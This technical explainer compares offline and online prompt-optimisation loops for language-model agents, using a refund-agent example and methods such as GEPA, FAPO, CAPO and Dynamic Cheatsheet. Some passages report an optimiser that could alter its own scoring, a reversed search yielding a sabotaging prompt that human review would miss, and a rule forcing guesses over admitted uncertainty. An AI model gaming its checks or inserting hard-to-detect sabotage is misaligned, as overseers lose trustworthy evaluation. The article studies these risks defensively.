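# Offline and online prompt optimisation for deployed language model agents: how they differ and which is safer

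## What is a prompt-tuning loop, and what makes it offline or online?

A prompt-tuning loop is an automated procedure that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. The agent attempts some tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, a language model uses the scores to draft new instructions, and a rule determines whether the draft replaces the current ones. The underlying model does not change. Developers can run the loop before the agent is released, every few weeks on records of past work, or continuously while the agent is serving users. A loop that finishes before release is usually called "offline", and one that runs during service is usually called "online". Each label covers several separate decisions, and the risk depends more on those decisions than on the label.

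An agent is a system in which a language model works through several steps and uses tools. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model, a context and a set of tools, joined by code that sets the control flow. The context consists of the prompt, which is the standing text the model receives with every task, and the memory, which is whatever the agent's software has saved from earlier tasks and feeds back in. Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment. Prompt and memory are both part of the text the model reads before it acts, so Gao and colleagues treat "prompt optimisation" and "memory evolution" as mostly interchangeable terms.

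### Changing text and changing weights

The other way to change an agent is to change its model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and fine-tuning adjusts them by training the model further on chosen examples. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over many tasks, uses separate symbols for the weights and for everything the agent retains outside them. An agent can learn by updating either or both.

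Text is easier to work with than model weights. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and the infrastructure to train them (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026, *Decoupling Memory from Context*), whereas a person can open a written memory, correct a line and copy it into another agent. Optimising text is also cheap. *Decoupling Memory from Context* estimates that building a memory for financial reasoning tasks costs between $5 and about $390, depending on the method and the model, and *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $1.60 for one optimised prompt.

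Many developers also have fewer options for fine-tuning. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users, according to its *Model optimization* guide. Existing customers can start training jobs through January 6, 2027, according to a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The software company Tessl quotes OpenAI's explanation to developers: "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is a vendor's explanation for closing a product, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the prices above.

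However, *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) explains that prompting only searches among the behaviours a fixed model can already produce, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours it can produce. For example, no instruction will get a model to read a scanned receipt if it cannot read images.

An optimised prompt is easy to inspect and reverse, whereas exploits that a model has learned in its weights are harder to find by inspection. But reading a new sentence in a prompt is much easier than working out what an agent will do with it across ten thousand cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a short change to a prompt can cause broad unintended behaviour.

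### The four parts of the loop

A prompt-tuning loop needs a graded dataset, a proposer, an evaluator and a gate. The graded dataset is a set of tasks, each with a reference answer, rubric or test for scoring a run (one attempt by the agent at one task). The proposer is the model that reads past runs and their scores, then writes a changed prompt. The evaluator, which may be code, a human or another language model, scores the runs. The gate is the rule for deciding whether the new prompt replaces the one in use.

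*Self-Evolving Agents*, an OpenAI tutorial by Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025), builds a prompt-tuning loop around an agent that summarises a pharmaceutical document. The dataset is about 70 sections of that document. The evaluator combines two code checks (whether the summary keeps the chemical names and whether it is near 100 words), a text-similarity measure and a GPT-4.1 judge. A model rewrites the prompt until the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, or until ten retries have failed and an engineer gets an alert. The tutorial uses OpenAI's Evals platform, which the company's *Deprecations* page scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026, but the design doesn't depend on that platform. With a fixed threshold, a new version can pass even if it is worse than the old one, so many gates compare the two directly.

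Singh and colleagues write down the objective that these methods share. The loop looks for the prompt $p$ that maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[R(\pi_\theta(p), x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a task drawn from $P$, the distribution of tasks the agent will face. $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the agent running with prompt $p$ on a model whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $R$ is the evaluator's score. One turn of the loop, with their symbols renamed, is

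$$p_{t+1} = \text{Gate}\big[\,p_t \oplus \text{Propose}(p_t, \phi_t)\,\big].$$

The proposer turns the feedback $\phi_t$ into an edit, $\oplus$ applies the edit, and the gate returns either the edited prompt or the old one.

Nobody can compute $J(p)$, because it averages over tasks that have not arrived yet. A loop instead estimates it with the average score on a stored set of tasks $D$. That estimate has variance $\sigma^2/|D|$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score on a single task, so using four times as many tasks halves the typical error. Adding more tasks like the stored ones does not correct the error that arises if those tasks differ from future ones, or if $R$ rewards the wrong thing.

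### One change, followed through twice

Suppose a shop runs an agent that decides refund requests, and customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. The shop has 300 past tickets, each labelled with the correct decision. Its engineers give 150 to the proposer, use 50 to choose between drafts and reserve 100 for the final gate.

With its current prompt the agent gets 111 of the proposer's 150 tickets right. Reading the 39 failures, the proposer finds 14 orders that came in two parcels, where the agent counted the 30 days from the first. It drafts two possible fixes:

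- **Draft A:** if an order arrived in several parcels, count the 30 days from the last one.
- **Draft B:** if the customer disputes the delivery date, use the date the customer gives.

Either draft would fix most of the 14. On the 50 tickets used to choose between drafts, the current prompt scores 37 and draft A scores 41. Draft B scores only 34, because some customers misremember the date or lie about it, so it goes no further. On the final 100 tickets, the current prompt gets 74 right and draft A gets 80, fixing eight tickets and breaking two. Those two are regressions, tasks the agent handled correctly before the change but fails after it. The shop's gate accepts a draft if the total rises and no more than three tickets regress, so draft A passes, and the engineers freeze the new prompt and release it. Before any customer encounters draft A, the agent has tried it on 150 tickets that the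 proposer never saw.

The same agent could instead learn from live tickets. At 9:00 on Monday it refuses a refund to a customer whose order came in two parcels. The customer objects that the second parcel arrived last week, and a human colleague checks, pays the refund and marks the agent's decision as wrong. The proposer has only this ticket to learn from, which isn't enough to choose between draft A and draft B because either would have given the right answer. Suppose it adds draft B to the agent's playbook, a stored list of lessons that the software places in the prompt. When another customer claims at 9:06 that a jacket delivered in March arrived only last week, the agent applies the new lesson and pays the refund.

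The online loop uses draft B to answer the 9:06 customer as soon as it is written, before anyone has tested it. The offline loop produced the same bad instruction but ran it only on stored tickets, so the mistake only wasted a little computing. Grading may also hide the mistake in the online loop. This customer is delighted, so a shop that scores live tickets by customer satisfaction will record a success.

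### Three arrangements

Offline optimisation means tuning on stored tasks and freezing the finished version before users meet it, as the shop did with draft A.

Periodic re-tuning repeats that work on tasks drawn from production logs, with a test before each release. The agent optimizer that Microsoft (2026) introduced in June fits this pattern. According to the company's account, *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, the tool drafts candidates and scores them with the same evaluators and dataset as the current version. A developer reviews the result, and the best candidate ships as a new version that the team can roll back. Developers read the production records and add test cases or adjust the evaluators before starting another round, so the records do not go directly into the optimiser. At the shop, Monday's complaint would become another graded ticket in next month's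 dataset.

Online adaptation means changing the agent's prompt or memory while it serves real tasks, so that what it learns from one task affects the next. Hu's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studies a strict form in which the agent sees each task only once, as in deployments where actions have lasting consequences and a retry may be impossible.

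The measure of success shifts with the arrangement. An offline loop answers only for the prompt it ends with. For an agent that changes as it goes, Gao and colleagues set a cumulative objective: choose the update rule $f$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} U(A_j, x_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = f(A_j, \tau_j, r_j),$$

where $A_j$ is the agent as it stands at task $x_j$, $U$ measures how well it does, and $\tau_j$ and $r_j$ are the record of the run and the feedback on it. Every intermediate version counts, because each one served somebody.

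| | Offline optimisation | Periodic re-tuning | Online adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the change | Before release | Between releases | During service |
| Test before use | Usual | Always | Often none |
| Source of the grade | Reference answers or rubrics | Graded tasks from logs | Feedback from the live task |
| Approval | Usually a developer | Usually a developer | Usually automatic |
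| Users exposed | All, at release | All, or a small share first | The next user, then all |

### Five choices inside two words

These are the usual settings, and little forces the entries in a column to go together.

Papers use "online" and "offline" differently, so the words don't always show whether a method runs before or after release. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) calls a method online if it runs the agent afresh in its environment at every step rather than working from stored records. By that definition, a search that does this is online even if it ends months before release. Gao and colleagues also count learning in a simulated environment as online. Some methods, such as ACE, which builds up a playbook, can run either before release or during service.

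Whether a loop tests prompts before use is a separate choice from when it runs. Optimisers such as GEPA rerun the agent to score each draft prompt, but Singh and colleagues skip this step. They give a coding agent a file of stored runs, ask it to work out what goes wrong, and use whatever prompt it writes, with no gate and no held-out set (graded tasks that the proposer never sees). In September 2026, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, this offline loop raised success on simulated retail service tasks from 32.5% to 40.0%, and the average gain across four benchmarks was 16.6 percentage points. The researchers measured these gains in tests they ran afterwards, so a team that followed the recipe without those tests would ship an untested prompt. Results also varied between prompts, and on telecom tasks the three that the method produced averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

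Online loops can have gates. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems that update memory between tasks put every update straight into use. It introduces Janus, a controller that checks some updates first. Janus turns each version of the memory into a vector and tracks the direction in which recent updates have moved it. When a new update points more than 90 degrees away from that direction, Janus runs the old and new memories on about 25 earlier tasks and keeps the better one. Other updates go through unchecked. In June 2026, on streams of benchmark questions with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding Janus to existing memory systems raised their average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points. How often Janus acts as a gate depends on the material. With one memory system on Qwen3-8B, it checked 72% of updates on graduate-level science questions and 12% on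 programming problems.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, test every update. Their agent repairs faulty programs in rounds. Four tasks supply the feedback for a new lesson, and four different tasks, plus checks on earlier kinds of task, decide whether the lesson replaces the current one:

$$K_{t+1} = \begin{cases} K'_t & \text{if the gate accepts,} \\ K_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

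Over 27 task sequences with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent accepted 63 lessons, and the researchers observed no case in which accepting one did harm. This online loop is stricter about testing before use than the offline method of Singh and colleagues.

The source of the grade also varies in both kinds of loop. Kwatra and colleagues let either human reviewers or a model judge grade the same agent. An offline loop may have only a judge's opinion to go on, while an online coding agent can run the program it has just repaired to see whether it works. Refund decisions are harder to grade online because a live ticket doesn't come with the correct answer.

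Whether a person must approve changes to the prompt is a policy choice. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) lets the developer decide whether a person approves each change or a workflow merges and deploys changes automatically. Microsoft keeps a human reviewer because it has seen fixes pass the evaluation and then cause regressions on inputs the evaluation didn't cover. An online loop could also have a reviewer. The shop could hold Monday's lesson until a supervisor has read it at noon, and the agent would still learn the same day.

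The last choice is how many users a change reaches. Microsoft's tool replaces the whole production version at once, but the company is building support for canary releases, which send a fraction of traffic to the new version first. A change can also be limited to certain types of task. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues held the proposed lessons, the gate's decisions and the agent's answers fixed, and varied only which tasks received an accepted lesson. When every task received it, the average score was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned anything. The score was 0.816 when the lesson went only to the kind of task it came from. The refund agent could similarly have applied Monday's lesson only to orders that came in several parcels, which would at least have prevented it from affecting the jacket case.

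## How do offline optimisers search for a better prompt?

An offline optimiser searches by trial and error, guessing at a better prompt and then testing it. It has to guess because calculus can show how to adjust a model's weights to raise the score, but there is no comparable method for words. The guesses have improved since 2022, mostly because optimisers now use more information about what went wrong when writing a new prompt.

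### From sampled wording to written criticism

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which a language model writes a pool of candidate instructions. A second model uses each instruction to answer a set of questions, the answers are graded, and APE keeps the instruction with the best score. The chosen instruction matched or beat a human-written one on all 24 tasks in one benchmark and 17 of 21 in another.

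OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), adds a record of earlier attempts. It gives the proposer a list of past instructions with their scores. The proposer then writes new instructions, which OPRO scores and adds to the list. A sample list in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) contains opening phrases for answers to school arithmetic problems. "The answer is" scores 51 out of 100 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The list shows the proposer which phrase did better, but not why.

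This kind of search suited earlier models. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios et al., 2026) describes early prompt optimisation as a search for wording that would draw out knowledge the model already had. Newer models follow instructions well enough for a prompt to hold a whole strategy learned from past runs, so the proposer's understanding of the failures matters more.

ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), runs the prompt on a small batch of tasks, has a language model write a description of the prompt's flaws, and edits the prompt to correct them. Each round produces many edited prompts and keeps the best few for the next, a procedure called beam search. A survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), reports that ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by up to 31%. *TextGrad*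 (2024) extends written criticism to systems with several steps. It turns criticism of the final answer into criticism of the step that produced it, and repeats this back to the earliest prompt.

Researchers call this criticism a "textual gradient", after the gradients used to train a model's weights. Vassilyev and colleagues accept the comparison only as describing the role the criticism plays, because a written diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient cannot. The optimiser therefore still has to check whether an edit based on the diagnosis helped.

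MIPRO, introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), searches over worked examples as well as instructions. It collects examples for the prompt by running the system, drafts several instructions for each step, then looks for the best combination. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran a later version, MIPROv2, with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. A two-step system with that many options for each step would have $(18 \times 18)^2$, or about 105,000, combinations. MIPROv2 can't run them all, so it uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model of which choices tend to score highly, uses that model to pick the next combination to test, and updates the model with the result.

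### GEPA, step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in the same paper, and most of the 2026 methods compare themselves with it. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and works as follows:

1. Split the graded tasks in two. One part supplies feedback for writing edits. The other, the validation set, serves only for choosing between prompts.
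2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on three feedback tasks.
3. Show the proposer the prompt, the records of the three runs, the scores and any text the evaluator produced. The proposer writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it unless the average score rises.
5. Run a surviving prompt on every validation task and add it to the pool with its scores.
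6. Return to step 2 until the budget of runs is spent, then output the prompt with the highest validation average.

If the agent has several prompts, for example one for searching and one for answering, GEPA edits them in turn, one per round.

The evaluator's text matters because many evaluators have useful information that the score leaves out. A code evaluator may get a detailed error message from the compiler and then reduce it to a score of zero. GEPA passes on the message along with the score. In the refund shop, the evaluator could report that the agent counted 30 days from the first parcel, which is much more useful to the proposer than only learning that the ticket was wrong.

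GEPA also instructs the proposer to write down facts specific to the task, since the agent may not have them next time. One prompt in the experiments started as a single line instructing the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the documents found so far. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the new prompt instructs the model to search for the region.

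Re-testing an edit on three tasks takes few runs, but it is a weak filter. Suppose an agent passes each of three tickets half the time, purely by chance, and the proposer makes an edit that has no effect. The scores before and after the edit will tie with probability 20/64, and the useless edit will score higher in half of the remaining cases, or about 34% of the time. The validation set is meant to catch edits that pass the re-test by luck.

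GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to edit next is the "Pareto" in its name. Suppose the refund shop has three prompts in its pool and scores each reply from 0 to 1 against a rubric. With only four validation tickets, the scores might be:

| | Two parcels | Late gift | Damaged item | Disputed date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
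| Prompt 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.60 |

GEPA finds the best score on each ticket (in bold) and lists every prompt that reaches it. All three prompts are on the list. GEPA then removes any prompt that another one matches or beats on every ticket, so it removes prompt 2 because of prompt 1. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks one of them at random to edit, weighted by the number of tickets on which each is best, so it picks prompt 1 with 75% probability and prompt 3 with 25%.

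An optimiser that always edited the prompt with the highest average score would keep working on prompt 1. A beam search that kept the top two would drop prompt 3, the only one that can handle a disputed date. Agrawal and colleagues tested all three selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search.

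GEPA has an optional step, called Merge, that combines improvements from separate lines of edits. For example, if one line has improved the search prompt and another has improved the answering prompt, GEPA can use both improved prompts.

### What GEPA gained, and on which models

The main experiments, from 2025, cover six benchmarks: questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), fact-checking (HoVer), precise instructions about form (IFBench), keeping personal details from an untrusted model (PUPA) and two sets of mathematics problems. Average gains over the unoptimised system, in percentage points, were:

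| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +9.6 | +12.2 |
| GEPA with Merge | +7.2 | +13.3 |
| MIPROv2 | +2.6 | +5.6 |
| TextGrad | not tested | +6.1 |
| GRPO (trains the weights) | +3.7 | not tested |

The paper's main reported gain of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, was measured on GPT-4.1 mini with Merge. Merge lowered performance on Qwen3 8B, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute this drop to using the same settings for both models.

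GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. In these experiments it ran each training task 12 times, compared the scores of those runs and adjusted the model's weights to favour the better ones. GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA, but on the AIME-2025 mathematics problems it scored 32% and GRPO scored 38%.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO is true, but it makes GEPA look more efficient than it was. The figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used its fixed allowance of 24,000. GRPO training didn't help on that benchmark, and the model's score fell from 36.9% to 35.9%. GEPA also kept searching after run 678. Its full budget averaged 3,936 runs per benchmark, about a sixth of GRPO's, which is still a large saving.

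Both models in the table are much weaker than today's best, so stronger models may not improve by the same amount. There is some evidence that the prompts themselves work across models. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose by 9 points, more than when MIPROv2 optimised prompts for it directly.

The researchers also reversed the goal of the search, rewarding GEPA for prompts that described the task correctly but made the agent fail. GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt contained remarks about honey and the length of the Nile, and it led the model to end most replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A person approving that prompt might have thought it odd, but could hardly have predicted the drop in accuracy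 by reading it.

### Diagnosing a failure before editing

GEPA's proposer reads three runs and writes a prompt. Two systems from 2026 put more work into diagnosing failures, using coding agents that can open files, run programs and trace a failure to its cause.

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser built at Cisco. It records the input and output of every step, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, groups the failures by the step where they began. Claude Code tries prompt edits first. If those stop helping and the evidence suggests the system's structure is at fault, it may change settings or add steps where the task's rules allow. A separate reviewer agent checks each proposal for leaked test data and for attempts to alter the scoring.

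On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, FAPO sorted the failures into 13 answers that were nearly right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule about brevity raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70.3%. The benchmark gives zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so guessing instead of refusing can't lower the score. A company using an agent to handle refunds might well prefer one that admits it doesn't know.

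In June 2026, FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons across GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3-12B, by 14.1 points on average. Most of that margin comes from six comparisons in which FAPO changed the system itself, which GEPA could not do, for instance by adding code that enforced formatting rules. FAPO led those six by 33.8 points on average. In the other 12, it changed only prompts. It won nine of them, and its average lead across the 12 works out at about 4.3 points. Better diagnosis therefore seems to help, but by far less than 14.1 points.

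*AutoSaddler*, by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and three Asian universities, edits an agent's tools and control code as well as its prompts. A diagnosis agent reads that agent's failed runs and source code, considers rival explanations for the failures and writes a patch. The patch must improve the score on the batch of tasks that led to it. AutoSaddler then runs the patched agent on a separate development set, and another agent records what the patch fixed and what it broke.

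In August 2026, AutoSaddler with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rate on GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, from 53.0% to 62.0%. GEPA reached 54.6%. These results come from one optimisation run per method. A second AutoSaddler run reached 58.6%, so the size of its lead over GEPA is uncertain.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Success fell to 57.8% when they replaced the full diagnosis with a single quick reading of each failure. It fell to 50.6%, below the unoptimised agent, when they removed the development set and the record of what each patch broke. That version fixed about as many failing tasks as the full system but broke more of the tasks that had worked. One of its patches added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it whenever it tried to write to the user. On the development set, the share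 of previously solved tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%.

Text edits were also riskier than code edits. The two fixed similar shares of failures (58% and 55%), but text edits caused regressions at a rate of 17%, compared with 8% for code edits. A line of code can apply to one tool in one situation, whereas the agent reads every sentence of its prompt on every task.

### Working from stored runs

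Singh and colleagues' method, in which a coding agent writes a prompt from stored runs, suits a team that has thousands of records of past runs but no safe way to run the agent again. The researchers let the coding agent choose how to analyse the runs. In 24 logged sessions, it alternated between writing code to count things across all the runs and reading individual runs that stood out in the counts.

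Counting across runs exposes problems that are hard to see when reading three runs at a time. In one file, the agent under study had called the same lookup tool 284 times, and 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. On telephone support tasks, some customers had no service because of both a device setting and an unpaid bill, but no stored run had used the payment tool. The coding agent found this and wrote a rule about it, while GEPA, given the same runs, did not.

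Limited to the same small pool of tasks as the coding agent, GEPA gained 10.9 points on average, against the coding agent's 16.6. GEPA was at a disadvantage because it had no separate validation set. It had to select prompts using the same tasks it had learned from, and its telecom prompt ended up slightly worse than the original. It also had a budget of only 120 evaluations, compared with thousands of runs in the GEPA paper, although doubling the budget on telecom produced an identical prompt. When GEPA and another search method, SkillOpt, were given a proper validation set, one or the other came out ahead on three of the four benchmarks.

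Stored runs also limit what the method can learn. A count can show that the agent never used a tool, but the logs don't show what would happen if it did. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover behaviour absent from the logs, and that it may learn nothing from a file that is small or contains no failures.

### Setting limits as well as a target

All of these methods optimise a single score, but an agent can score well and still be unacceptable. For example, a refund agent could improve its accuracy by sending every difficult ticket to a human. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each escalation, but someone has to guess the right size of the penalty before the search begins.

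Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, let the team state limits directly. CAPO looks for the prompt $p$ that solves

$$\max_p R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(p) \le \tau_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $R$ is the average task score, $C_i$ is an average cost such as the escalation rate, and $\tau_i$ is the limit on that cost. During the search it ranks prompts by

$$\mathcal{J}(p, \lambda) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(C_i(p) - \tau_i\big).$$

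Each weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much breaking the limit $\tau_i$ counts against a prompt. After every round, CAPO changes the weight by $\beta(\bar{C}_i - \tau_i)$, where $\beta$ is a step size and $\bar{C}_i$ is the average cost of the top-ranked prompts. The weight rises when that average is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when it is under the limit. The proposer is also given the weights, so its edits concentrate on whichever limit the prompts are breaking.

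Suppose the shop allows the agent to escalate 15% of tickets. One prompt gets 80% of tickets right and escalates 30%, while another gets 74% right and escalates 12%. With a weight of 0.2, the first scores $0.80 - 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.77$ and the second scores $0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.03 = 0.746$, so the first scores higher even though it exceeds the limit. With $\beta = 2$, the weight then rises by $2 \times 0.15$ to 0.5. The scores become 0.725 and 0.755, so the second prompt, which stays within the limit, now scores higher.

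In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on simulated airline, retail and telecom service with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, setting limits on escalations, surplus tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations, while GEPA, which used a fixed score with equal weights, met every limit in one. Meeting the limits reduced task success in at least one combination. On airline tasks with GPT-5.1, CAPO's prompt solved 45%, the starting prompt 55% and GEPA's prompt 65%, but the latter two broke the limits.

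The search also tends to produce prompts that only just meet their limits. CAPO's airline prompt for GPT-5-mini used 104.9% more tool calls than the reference solution, when the limit was 105%. Dong and colleagues point out that meeting a limit on test tasks doesn't guarantee meeting it in deployment, and a prompt this close to the limit could easily exceed it on new tasks. When the researchers added noise to the cost measurements that guide the search, the airline and telecom prompts broke at least one limit. They advise keeping hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. In the shop, that could be a cap on payments that the payment software enforces, whatever the prompt tells the agent to do.

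### Why testing costs more than drafting

In a search like GEPA's, the bill is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx N\big[(2b + a|V|)\,c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{draft}}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of drafts, $b$ is the size of the small batch, $a$ is the share of drafts that pass it, $|V|$ is the number of validation tasks, and $c_{\text{run}}$ and $c_{\text{draft}}$ are the prices of one run and one draft. With a batch of three and 300 validation tasks, a draft that fails the first test costs six runs and a draft that passes costs 306.

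GEPA's figures fit this pattern. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, it called the proposer 64 times and ran the system 6,871 times. Testing 64 drafts on small batches takes about 384 runs, or 6% of the total, and validation accounts for most of the rest. GEPA without Merge cost only $86 across all the GPT-4.1 mini experiments, because the model was cheap and the tasks were short. The same number of runs would be very expensive for an agent that works for an hour on each task.

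Agrawal and colleagues suggest trying a smaller validation set, which would save money but make each score less reliable. AutoSaddler does more diagnosis so that it tests fewer bad drafts. On GAIA2 it reached its best development score after about 1,000 runs, while GEPA used about 2,800 and reached a lower score. The $1.60 that Singh and colleagues report for a prompt excludes the cost of generating the stored runs and of testing whether the prompt works.

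Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research, who draws on the release of the company's agent optimizer, also identifies evaluation, rather than the optimiser, as the main cost. The abstract of *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), a QCon AI talk scheduled for mid-December, adds that test environments must have no side effects. An offline search may attempt the same refund hundreds of times, so the shop needs a copy of its payment system that doesn't send real money.

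### Tasks missing from the dataset

If the graded tasks leave out a situation, a draft loses no points for handling it badly, however many times it is tested. Rare situations are easily missed. If one ticket in 200 involves a particular complication, a random sample of 300 tickets has a 22% chance of containing no example of it ($0.995^{300}$), and the 50 tickets that the shop uses to choose between drafts have a 78% chance.

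One of GEPA's benchmarks, IFBench, was built to test this. Its training and validation tasks use one collection of instructions about form, and its final test uses 58 kinds that aren't in that collection. GEPA improved Qwen3 8B by only 1.7 points on IFBench, compared with 20 points on HotpotQA, where the test questions resemble the training ones. With Merge, the IFBench score fell from 36.9% to 28.2%. The starting prompt was in the pool throughout, so the merged version must have done at least as well on the validation tasks to be selected. Those tasks couldn't reveal the drop because they contained only the familiar kinds of instruction.

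Some lessons carry over to unfamiliar cases. Kassianik and colleagues also tested FAPO on a security task that sorts software flaws into 263 categories. They had only 173 development cases, too few to cover every category, and they kept the rarest categories for the final test. FAPO still raised GPT-5's test accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%, partly by adding general conventions for telling similar categories apart. However, overall accuracy can rise even if accuracy on the unseen categories falls, because those categories are rare and contribute few test cases.

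The same problem arises when the agent's work changes after the search ends. If the refund shop starts selling fresh food next month, the agent will apply its 30-day rule to a box of strawberries. The engineers could not have discovered this from the 300 old tickets.

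## How does an agent rewrite its own instructions while in service?

An agent that learns in service repeats one cycle. It answers a task using the memory it has at that moment, receives some feedback, updates the memory and moves on to the next task. For task number $t$,

$$y_t = \text{Agent}(x_t, M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \text{Update}(M_t, x_t, y_t, \phi_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the task, $M_t$ is the memory, $y_t$ is the agent's run and $\phi_t$ is the feedback on it. Benchmarks that use this protocol grade $y_t$ before the update, so the agent gets no credit for learning the answer to a task it has already attempted.

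An early error can persist in two ways because the current memory appears in both equations. A wrong lesson stays in the memory until an update removes it. It also influences the agent's runs, which later updates use as input.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls the second route "error reproduction". In the refund shop, draft B told the agent to trust whatever delivery date a customer gives. After a week, the shop's records would contain dozens of tickets on which the agent did this and pleased the customer. If an engineer deletes the lesson but keeps the records, the agent can read them and write the same lesson again. The paper reports associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Its own design stores only runs and outcomes, writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. This prevents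 direct reuse of a bad lesson, although the runs that the lesson influenced remain in the store.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet: rewriting the whole memory

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in two roles. As the generator, the model answers the task with the memory in its prompt. As the curator, it reads the old memory, the task and the answer, then writes a complete new memory, in which it may add, correct or drop strategies. The curator never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution worked. In a second version, the system first looks up the three most similar earlier tasks and updates the memory before answering.

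The method works well when one solution applies to many tasks and the model finds it. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination, stored it and reused it, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and its accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%.

The weakness is that the curator must copy out everything worth keeping every time. Suzgun and colleagues saw it sometimes write a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of the content itself, which leaves the next task without those lessons.

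### How a memory collapsed in one step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an extreme case while running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any adaptation. The researchers call this "context collapse".

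The agent started using the new memory immediately, without any check on the update. Even a crude rule, such as rejecting any update that deletes more than half of the memory, would have blocked this one.

Damage that builds up slowly is harder to catch. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles it could already solve without a memory. The model still solved every puzzle when it summarised all the solutions in one pass, but only 52.6% of them by the tenth round when it updated its memory after each puzzle. The solutions were the same and all correct, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop. The researchers suggest that early summaries anchor later ones, which lets small mistakes compound.

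Stronger models delay this decline but do not prevent it. In another of their experiments, a coding agent had full control over its memory for 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

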